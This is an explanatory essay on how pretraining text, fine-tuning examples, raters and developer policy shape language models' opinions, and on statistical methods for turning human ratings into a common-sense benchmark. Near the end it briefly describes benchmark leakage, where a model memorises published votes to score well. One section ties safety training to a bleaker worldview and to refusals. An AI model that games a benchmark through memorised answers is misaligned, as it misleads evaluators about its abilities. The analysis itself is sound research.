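A base model picks up a belief from text that states it or takes it for granted. But how often people write a belief down is a poor guide to how many of them hold it, partly because people seldom mention what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) point out that most people agree bananas are typically yellow, yet "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

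Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with the colours mentioned in books. In the books, a colour word came directly before about 6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and about 20 percent of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Language models of the time, such as GPT-2, matched the skewed colours in the text more closely than the colours people reported. Text can also misrepresent how common events are. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes are probably more common.

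Larger models partly overcome this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 could overcome some of the misleading word pairs. They probably learn the answer from other sentences. For example, a recipe that says to wait until the bananas are no longer green implies that ripe ones are another colour. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that models trained on captioned pictures still did badly at kinds of reasoning that captions rarely spell out, and that captions written by models had similar gaps.

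Opinions are harder to infer from indirect evidence than colours are. If most people in a town disapprove of divorce but never write about it, little else in the training text will reveal their view.

Some groups also write far more than others. In an invented town, 900 people think breakfast should be hot and 100 think cold. Each person in the majority writes one page a year, and one page in 100 mentions breakfast. Each person in the minority writes ten pages a year, and one page in 20 mentions it. The minority therefore writes 50 pages a year that mention breakfast, while the majority writes nine.

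statements = people × pages per person × share of pages that mention the belief

hot: 900 × 1 × 0.01 = 9

cold: 100 × 10 × 0.05 = 50

A tenth of the town writes 85 percent of the statements. A model trained on these pages would learn to predict that people write in favour of cold breakfasts, but it could not learn from them that most people in the town disagree.

Such imbalances exist even within one language. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a collection of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, of which 87.8 percent is news and other web text, mostly from outlets in Afghanistan. The collection contains too little of the Pashto spoken in Pakistan and abroad, so a developer could add it to a model's training text and still leave out many Pashto speakers.

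### What developers keep

Developers then filter the text, which decides whose writing the model learns from. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch collection, uses mostly curated and moderated sources. It treats Reddit and general web crawls with caution because they may contain many discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. This is a sensible way to reduce abuse, but someone has to decide which opinions are outdated, and people who write only on forums lose their influence on the model.

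The best measurements of what remains concern politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the English text used to train three open models and had two language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
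| Dolma 3 | pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Example answers | post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Nearly all the documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. The comparison is of documents, not people, and it doesn't show which countries or social classes the writers came from.

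Filtering seems to have had little effect on the overall direction of the data's political leaning. Positions on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, were very similar across the four pretraining collections, with an average correlation of 0.96. The two least filtered, RefinedWeb and The Pile, differed from the others mainly in the strength of their leaning on foreign and economic policy.

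Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. Across the eight policy areas, a model's positions correlated with those in its training text at 0.88 on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the text caused the positions, because each correlation rests on only eight points. The training collections are also so alike that a model's answers would probably match one it had never seen. The base version of Olmo 3 is more informative, because it already leaned the same way as the post-trained versions. Post-training therefore didn't create that lean, though it may have strengthened it.

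### Who writes the example answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this affected four base models' positions on 11 contested topics. At regular points during training, they asked the models 550 questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

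The training examples quickly made a large difference to the model's answers. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of model-written tasks and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

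The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse such questions or stay neutral. Bhatia and colleagues think this is why the Llama model became neutral. If they are right, OpenAI's staff and raters helped shape the Llama model's position on immigration, though they had no part in building the model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled whose opinions the examples contained. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures of the answers, from entirely one group's to entirely the other's, and scored each model:

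agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers would give Democratic answers 70 percent of the time if it copied its training mixture exactly. On reworded versions of the training questions, however, the models' answers were on average about 12 points further from an even split than the mixture was. A group that supplied 30 percent of the examples could therefore expect the model to agree with it well under 30 percent of the time.

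Scoring only the model's most likely answer might have caused part of this exaggeration, but the models still exaggerated the imbalance when the researchers used the full probabilities. The exaggeration was about 15 points after supervised fine-tuning alone and about 4 points when preference training and then reinforcement learning followed. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training material, the models moved towards the better-represented group but generally leaned towards it less than the training mixture did.

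The experiment overstates how much the groups disagree, because it counts two groups as disagreeing if their most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, even when the overall spread of their answers is similar. This doesn't affect the main finding that a majority among the examples can become a larger majority in the model.

Further fine-tuning on balanced examples brought a partisan model back to an even split, but direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, left it almost as partisan as before. Liu and colleagues then had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, school subjects or arithmetic, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the partisan models' leanings, although these tests don't ask for political opinions. Developers often train models on other models' output, which may be one reason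 models from different companies resemble each other.

A model can even learn a belief from example answers that don't state it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 340 reactions, all written as if by someone with one particular belief about themselves, for example that they were incapable or lovable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

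The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to each situation, one for each belief. Before training, models chose any given belief about 17 percent of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time on kinds of question not included in training, such as why something had happened or how they would cope. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

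The belief also changed the models' behaviour. On factual questions that both could answer, models trained to sound incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to sound capable. Presenting the same sentences as another person's thoughts weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

These were beliefs about the self, so the study doesn't show that a writer's views on marriage or manners would spread the same way. But it suggests that developers can't rule out a writer's influence by checking the examples for explicit opinions.

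### Who rates the answers

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and scores new answers in their place. In theory, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

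β sets how much the ratings count. Suppose someone asks a model to name the greatest thing in the world, and it gives "freedom" a probability of 0.6 and "love" 0.2. The raters prefer "love", and its reward is 1 point higher. If β is 1, the odds of "freedom" against "love" fall from 3 to about 1.1 (3 / 2.72). The model still slightly favours "freedom" because the ratings adjust what it had already learned rather than replacing it.

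Earlier training can also affect the reward, because developers build reward models from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, those based on Llama tended to score words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models tended to give higher scores to words about relationships. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same ratings, but the Llama version scored "freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "love" highest. The underlying pretrained models already differed in the same way.

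The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical ratings. The gap narrowed as they added ratings, and the two were close after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between these models and ones based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) used a similar design, combining two starting models with two sets of feedback and two training methods. According to Christian and colleagues, it also found that the choice of starting model had a lasting effect.

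Ordinary ratings may also contain little information about opinions. In the standard preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the chosen and rejected answers usually took nearly the same position, so the model learned little from them about which position to take. They call the resulting changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca's examples had raised support for immigration. Preference training could change a model's positions substantially when they built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed.

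Little is known about the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes them as paid workers, often hired through crowdwork sites or contractors, and argues that shared working conditions may bias many of them in the same way. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI, when training GPT-3, selected annotators who often agreed with one another (76 percent of the time). Selecting for agreement makes the ratings more consistent, but it may also exclude people with unusual views.

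Academic work is not much more open about annotation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reviewed language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that they often describe their annotation in ways that are hard to interpret consistently.

Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings and found that some raters were systematically inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who removes such raters as quality control therefore also changes whose judgements form the majority.

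Raters' backgrounds don't always matter, though. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better action in various scenarios. Nationality, age and gender made little difference to how often they favoured actions that showed a given trait. Groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more varied group of raters would produce a very different model.

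### What the developer's rules require

Developers write instructions for raters, principles for judging answers, and system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. A rating can therefore reflect the rater's own opinion, the developer's instructions, or both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders can't check whether companies' models behave as the raters' instructions specified, because the companies keep this work private.

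A comparison of Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training gives the clearest sign that such training can move a model away from people's beliefs in general. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave both versions an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (having intentions of its own). Scores run from 0 to 5, and 5,171 adults had already answered the questionnaire.

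| | Average adult | Standard deviation | Llama before post-training | Llama after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 0.73 | within the human range | below it |
| Safe | 2.88 | 0.91 | within the human range | below it |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 0.77 | just below the human range | no significant change |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.15 | within the human range | below it |

As a group, eight post-trained models from six companies also scored below the human average on all four scales. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in users' requests may teach it that the world is dangerous. They cite Kim and colleagues, who suppressed the internal activity behind refusals in smaller Llama and Gemma models and found that the models' answers to belief surveys moved closer to people's. If this explanation is right, a safety policy gave the eight models a view of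 the world that the policy's writers may not share.

The base model may have looked human partly because its answers were noisy, so the "before" scores need some caution. Someone who chose answers at random would average 2.5, which is within one standard deviation of the human average for "safe" and "alive" and only just outside it for "good". Base models can also be poor at answering questionnaires. Those that Liu and colleagues used picked the first option at least 95 percent of the time. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had their base model reply in words instead, but its answers still varied more than the post-trained version's.

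The low scores after post-training are harder to dismiss, because random answers wouldn't produce them. But Meta's post-training combined example answers, human ratings and safety training, and we can't tell which of these caused the low scores from comparing one model before and after. The adults were also volunteers, mostly from the United States, so they don't represent people in general.

Written instructions can change a model's stated beliefs without further training. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the eight models a 171-word system prompt about mindfulness and care for others, their average scores for "safe" and "alive" moved closer to the human average. A developer's instructions could therefore have a similar effect, but this result doesn't show what the instructions in any commercial product do.

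### Text, raters or policy?

Each of the three explanations predicts something that researchers can look for.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Base models lean the same way as finished ones, and different base models stay different after identical ratings | Olmo 3 leaned the same way throughout, and reward models kept part of the difference between their base models |
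| Raters and writers of examples | Changing whose answers a developer uses changes the model's beliefs | Small models followed the better-represented group, but ordinary ratings often contained little difference of opinion |
| Developer policy | Post-training can move a model away from every group, especially on safety and contested topics | Llama's answers about the world became bleaker after post-training |

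Training text best explains why models from different countries lean the same way. Their developers employ different people and answer to different governments, but many of them use similar English web text. The simplest version of this explanation fails, though, because Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text also leaned towards Western values when Nguyen and Ahmad placed them on the cultural map. English text, or answers copied from American models, may have outweighed the Chinese text, but nobody has tested this directly.

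The clearest finding from the controlled experiments is that example answers can change a model's opinions. The experiments don't show that the people who write examples cause the Western lean of commercial models, because researchers deliberately chose one-sided examples. The evidence that raters influence a model's opinions is weaker. Their choices could matter a great deal if developers asked them to compare opposing opinions, but in the standard data they mostly compare answers that agree with each other.

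A developer's policy best explains answers that few people would give, such as a refusal to say whether divorce is acceptable. It could also explain part of the loss of variety in post-training. The three explanations overlap, because policy determines which text the developer keeps, whom it hires and what it tells them. None of these experiments traced an everyday belief, such as what colour a bride should wear, from the training text to the finished assistant.

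Outsiders can't properly test the first two explanations on closed models. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that the makers of ChatGPT and Claude don't disclose exactly what is in their training text. Without that text or the base models, outsiders can't tell which leanings a model had before raters' feedback shaped it, and without the raters' identities and instructions, they can't compare the raters' opinions with the model's. They can partly test the policy explanation by checking whether a model's answers follow its developer's published rules. To show that the rules caused those answers, they would need a version of the model trained without the rules, which only the developer could make.

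## How can human ratings be combined into a benchmark?

Outsiders can't see whose beliefs shaped a commercial model, but they can ask a community to rate a set of claims and compare the model's answers with the ratings. Turning the ratings into a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, means combining many people's opinions into a standard for scoring answers. Each choice in that process can change which answers count as right.

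### Choosing the people

Suppose that 80 percent of group A accept a claim, but only 10 percent of group B do. If a sample is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, most raters accept the claim:

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59

If the sample contains equal numbers from both groups, most raters reject it:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45

The keyed answer changes from "agree" to "disagree" once group A makes up less than about 57 percent of the sample, even though nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen in practice. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one in Whiting and Watts's survey, so a claim that divided the parties this sharply would probably have had a majority there but not in a balanced sample.

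Weighting the sample to match the country's population gives the right national majority. But nine in ten people in group B still reject the claim, so a model that accepts it will seem wrong to them. Reporting results separately for each group would show this disagreement. It costs more because each group needs its own raters, and someone has to choose the groups in advance.

### Choosing the claims and the questions

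A designer who kept only claims with at least 80 percent agreement would keep the claim above if the raters all came from the same group, but drop it in both mixed samples. Filters like this are common, and they remove the claims that best show whose common sense a model has learned.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that their 4,407 claims probably don't represent everything people treat as common sense. For example, few require working out what another person thinks or feels. The researchers suggest building a larger collection from an established classification of common-sense topics, in several languages and with more concrete tasks.

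The form of a question affects how much we can learn from each answer. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) reports that about five true-or-false questions were needed to match the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question. This is presumably because a person who doesn't know the answer guesses right half the time on a true-or-false question but hardly ever on a fill-in-the-blank one.

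Clearer wording can also remove a lot of disagreement between raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. These three doctoral students and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. The students measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On one task, judging whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 when they relabelled the texts using clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, but two small models agreed less, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

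Everyday claims could be clarified in a similar way. "People usually open a window when they feel hot" would rule out the strict reading that led GPT-4o to reject the original sentence. But a claim with every exception spelled out no longer tests what people take for granted. Clearer wording also can't remove a real difference of belief. If group B still rejects a claim after a careful rewrite, it is more likely than before that the two groups disagree about the same thing.

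### How many raters does a claim need?

Twelve of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. We can estimate support in the population they came from by assuming that, before the survey, every level from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' theorem then weights each level by how probable it would make a result of 12 out of 21. About 74 percent of the weight falls on levels above one half, so there is roughly a one in four chance that most of the population rejects the saying. The true level of support could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 76 percent. These estimates assume that the raters were a random sample of the population, which online workers are not.

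Close claims need far more raters than lopsided ones. The table shows how often a random sample's majority would match the population's.

| Share of the population that accepts the claim | 23 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 69 percent of the time | 84 percent |
| 60 percent | 84 percent | 98 percent |
| 80 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |

Collecting 101 ratings for "A ball is round" would be wasteful. A designer could start with about 20 ratings per claim and collect more only when the result is close.

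Designers can also use a small pilot to estimate how many ratings they need. If ρ is the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, cites an earlier collection of human drawings in which single ratings of creativity had a reliability of 0.39 and averages of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.39, *PainterBench* would need to average five of them to reach its target of 0.75. It estimated the single-rating reliability for its own drawings from a pilot with 30 drawings, and settled on 12 ratings per question.

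The formula assumes that different raters' errors are unrelated, and it doesn't account for errors that one person repeats. Somebody who rejects any claim with an exception will do so throughout the survey, so averaging over claims won't cancel out these errors. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many raters per item make a statistical test of a model reliable. When the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one measure for a dataset about chatbot safety. For a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches of items.

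When each group of people rates a different batch of claims, a strict group makes its whole batch look less commonsensical. Whiting and Watts avoided this by giving each person 50 claims picked at random.

### Counting votes and keeping the split

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine ratings. It gives every claim one answer, but it treats a vote of 12 to 9 the same as a vote of 21 to 0.

The alternative is to keep the full distribution of answers. For the saying about showing up, the target is then 57 percent agreement. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.57 matches it exactly, while one that gives 0.99 is 0.42 away in total variation distance, although majority vote would mark both correct.

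A full distribution is harder for a survey to measure and for a model to match. If exactly 57 percent of a population accepted a claim, samples of 21 people would miss that figure by nearly nine percentage points on average. Even a model that predicted the true share exactly would appear wrong by that much, so small differences between models on a single claim mean very little.

### Inferring the answers from agreement

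Both of these rules count everyone's rating equally. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory, which weights people's answers unequally, for anthropologists who don't know the right answers about a culture or which of their informants know them. It relies on the fact that people who know the answers agree with one another, while people who are guessing agree only by chance.

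The theory assumes that one set of answers applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions. This likelihood is the person's competence. People who don't know an answer guess, and on a true-or-false question they are right half the time. If two people have competences D₁ and D₂, then:

share of matching answers = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

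D₁D₂ = 2 × share of matching answers − 1

In an invented example, Ines and Tom give matching answers to 77 percent of a long list of questions, Ines and Raj to 72.5 percent, and Tom and Raj to 65 percent. The products of each pair's competences are therefore 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Only competences of 0.9 for Ines, 0.6 for Tom and 0.5 for Raj give these products, so we can calculate all three without an answer key.

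Someone's competence determines how much their answer counts. Allowing for lucky guesses, Ines is right 95 percent of the time, Tom 80 percent and Raj 75 percent, so the odds that each is right are 19, 4 and 3 to 1. Suppose that Ines calls a statement true and the other two call it false. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, then:

odds that it is true = 19 / (4 × 3) = 1.58

This is a probability of 61 percent, so Ines narrowly outweighs the two people who disagree with her. With more people, the equations rarely fit exactly, so researchers choose the competences that fit best.

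Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who had answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from agreement between students correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the inferred answers were right for 39 questions. The exception was a claim that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students believed. With only four students, two of them weak, the method still got 37 answers right.

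They also calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7, or 23 with an average of 0.5, are enough to settle at least 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence. These small numbers depend heavily on everyone sharing one set of answers.

Researchers can check that assumption with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in how people's answers match. If everyone shares one set of answers, a single pattern should dominate, with everyone positively related to it. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious. The strongest pattern accounted for 69 percent of the variation in how their answers matched, and the next for 8 percent. But when 23 people said whether the same diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the two strongest patterns accounted for 23 and 20 percent. Eleven of the 23 were negatively related to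 the first pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

For a common-sense benchmark, this check may be more useful than the weights, because it can show that a sample probably mixes people with different beliefs before anyone calculates a misleading average. The weights are risky when people hold different beliefs. "Competence" then largely measures whether someone belongs to the bigger group, so a person who knows a minority's customs perfectly could get a very low weight.

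The method also needs people to rate the same claims. Two participants in Whiting and Watts's survey had only 0.57 claims in common on average, which leaves almost no data for calculating how often a pair agrees. A designer using this method should give larger groups the same sets of claims.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule for choosing an answer when most people are wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of others would say yes. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. The rule chooses this "surprisingly popular"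 answer.

To explain why this works, they imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90 percent of people will say yes. If it isn't, 60 percent will still say yes, because the city is large and famous. A majority vote would therefore give "yes" in either world. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere in between, perhaps 75 percent on average. If 60 percent then vote yes, "yes" has done worse than predicted and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

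Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48 percent for the capitals but by only 14 percent for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people had predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

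Whiting and Watts's ratings don't contain the predictions this rule needs, because their survey asked only whether most other people would agree, not how many. A new survey could easily ask for a percentage. But the rule is designed to find truths that only a minority may know, which is almost the opposite of finding common sense. If most people in a community believe that Philadelphia is the capital and expect others to believe it too, that false belief is part of the community's common sense.

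The rule could help a designer find popular errors among factual claims, so that models don't lose marks for rejecting them. It is hard to justify for claims that have no factual answer. For example, 57 percent of raters agreed with the saying about showing up. If they had expected 75 percent agreement on average, the correct answer under the rule would be "disagree", although there is no fact about success that only the minority might know.

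### When majority answers contradict each other

Majority votes can cause trouble even when each one is beyond dispute. Here are some invented opinions about three linked claims:

| | Tomatoes are a fruit | All fruit belongs in a fruit salad | Tomatoes belong in a fruit salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom | yes | no | no |
| Raj | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

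Combining ratings by majority vote can produce inconsistent answers even when each person's opinions are consistent. For example, most people might say that tomatoes are a fruit, most that all fruit belongs in a fruit salad, and most that tomatoes don't belong in one. If a benchmark treats these majority answers as correct, only a model with inconsistent opinions can get full marks.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court with three judges. Two judges find that a contract was valid and two find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but only one judge finds both, so only one holds the defendant liable. They proved that for sets of claims linked in this way, no rule, including majority voting, can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all people alike, treat all claims alike, and always produce a complete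 and logically coherent set of answers.

A benchmark designer has to compromise, and one option is to let the votes on the premises decide the conclusion, as a court might. The benchmark would then treat "tomatoes belong in a fruit salad" as correct even though two of the three people reject it, so this method is a poor choice for testing what people believe.

Leaving some claims without a keyed answer works better. List and Pettit report that with three linked claims, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions. Fewer than a third of people then reject any given majority answer, so even together the rejecters can't include everyone, and at least one person must accept all three answers. Since that person is consistent, the answers are too. Each tomato claim has a majority of exactly two-thirds, so none of them would get a keyed answer.

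Keeping the full distribution of ratings avoids the problem without dropping anything. Agreement of 67, 67 and 33 percent describes three consistent people, and a model can match all three figures. Most of Whiting and Watts's claims are about unrelated subjects, so such contradictions are probably rare there. They would matter much more in a test of reasoning, where designers link claims on purpose.

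### The highest score a model could get

Chance variation among raters also limits how well any model can match them. The correlation of 0.60 between random halves of the human sample in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, known as the split-half reliability, describes samples with only 11 or 12 raters per claim. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample, which had twice as many:

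2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

A predictor that knew every claim's true score would still not match the observed scores perfectly, because they include chance errors. Its correlation with them would be the square root of their reliability:

√0.75 = 0.87

The highest correlation a model could reach with the human scores is considerably above 0.60, because errors in both halves of the ratings lower that figure. The best single model's correlation of 0.43 was about half of the maximum. Chance errors account for about 25 percent of the variation in the human scores, which leaves about 75 percent that a model could predict. All 35 models together explained 36 percent of the variation, roughly half of the predictable part.

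These estimates assume that the two halves measure the same thing equally well, and that the errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other and to the true scores. The formula also applies to averages, but commonsensicality is calculated using an absolute value and a square root. In addition, small samples make evenly divided claims look less divided than they are. The figure of 0.87 is therefore approximate. If it is about right, raising the reliability from 0.75 to 0.90 would take three times as many ratings, about 69 per claim and 304,000 in all.

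Reliable ratings can still be inaccurate. If every rater misread a claim in the same way, the ratings would be highly reliable, but the test would be measuring opinions about a different claim.

### Comparing a model with one more person

The way human ratings are combined can make a model appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other, a result researchers sometimes report. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows this by re-examining three tests in which people and models had judged programmers' work. In one test, six people rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change to their code, on how well each explained the reason for the change.

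On the 200 messages that divided people most, GPT-4 agreed with the median of six people's ratings at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, while the six people agreed with each other at only 0.40. This comparison favours GPT-4, because a median of six ratings contains less noise than one person's rating and is easier to match. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been due to chance. GPT-4 still had a small lead when it was compared with one person at a time.

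Testing only on messages that people disagree about also makes people look worse than they are. Suppose researchers select only the claims on which Tom and Raj gave opposite yes-or-no answers. Tom and Raj will agree on none of these, while Ines, or any model, will agree with one of the two every time. To remove this effect, He and colleagues used three raters' ratings to choose the contested messages and the other three raters' ratings to measure agreement. GPT-4's lead then shrank to 0.03. In another test, on summaries of code, a person put in the model's place appeared to beat the other people by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had.

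Across all items, the best model from each original study agreed with people less than a comparable person did, though the difference on one test could be due to chance. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The participants were programmers and students judging code, so the results may not apply to everyday claims, but the method does. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people had an advantage over models because each person's own vote counted towards the majority they were compared with. Leaving that vote out would remove this advantage.

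He and colleagues also propose a single score, on which 0 represents random ratings with the same overall frequencies as people's and 1 represents the level of agreement between people. Items on which people agree count for more. The score makes different tests easier to compare, but it gives little weight to the contested claims that show whose opinions a model's ratings match, so a common-sense benchmark shouldn't report it alone.

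### Do models disagree where people do?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean found that models and people had trouble with the same texts. They set aside one student's labels at a time and checked whether the other two students agreed. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, the models matched the student set aside 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 percent when they didn't. In the other seven studies, these figures were 81 and 65 percent. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students. In the seven studies with more reliable labels, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels differed rose from 7.5 to 25 percent.

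Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or instructions rather than mistakes by the models. They suggest using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. A benchmark designer could also use it to decide which common-sense claims need rewording or more raters.

They also had 165 online workers label some of the texts. The workers disagreed more about the texts that divided the students, but their labels matched the students' labels less well than recent models' labels did.

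The study can't show whether models notice when communities disagree. All three students were at Harvard, and the texts, unlike everyday claims, came with written instructions. If 13 models have learned from similar English text, they may all give the same answer to a question on which Nigerians and Americans differ.

Agreement among models is no substitute for agreement among people. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a benchmark of research questions in astronomy, for which a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other, and every pair of models agreed better than any model did with a human rater. A designer who saw only the models' labels might have thought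 the questions had clear answers.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* recommends measuring human agreement before scoring a model against the labels. This is good practice for everyday claims too, but low agreement shouldn't automatically disqualify a claim. The designer should first find out whether raters understood the claim differently. If they understood it the same way and still disagreed, it belongs in the benchmark, with its full distribution of answers.

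A designer who can't settle which answer is right can report a range. To estimate how many texts belong in a category, Nakamura and colleagues count all the ambiguous ones first as outside it and then as inside it. The same method works for a model's score. If 20 of 100 claims are ambiguous and a model matches the majority on 70 of the other 80, its score lies between 70 and 90 percent. Another model with a range of 75 to 95 percent may or may not be better.

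### Leakage and training for the score

Once a benchmark is public, its answers can end up in the text that developers use to train new models. Nguyen and colleagues have put their data and code online, so a future model could memorise how people voted on each claim. Memorising a vote of 12 to 9 would teach it only about those 21 people, whereas a model learns some common sense by reading repeatedly that balls are round.

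The standard precaution is to keep some claims private and check whether a model does much worse on them than on comparable public ones. Sampling error provides another check, because chance largely decides votes of 12 to 11. A model that matched nearly all of these narrow majorities would probably have seen the votes. A correlation with the published scores well above the ceiling of about 0.87 would be suspicious for the same reason.

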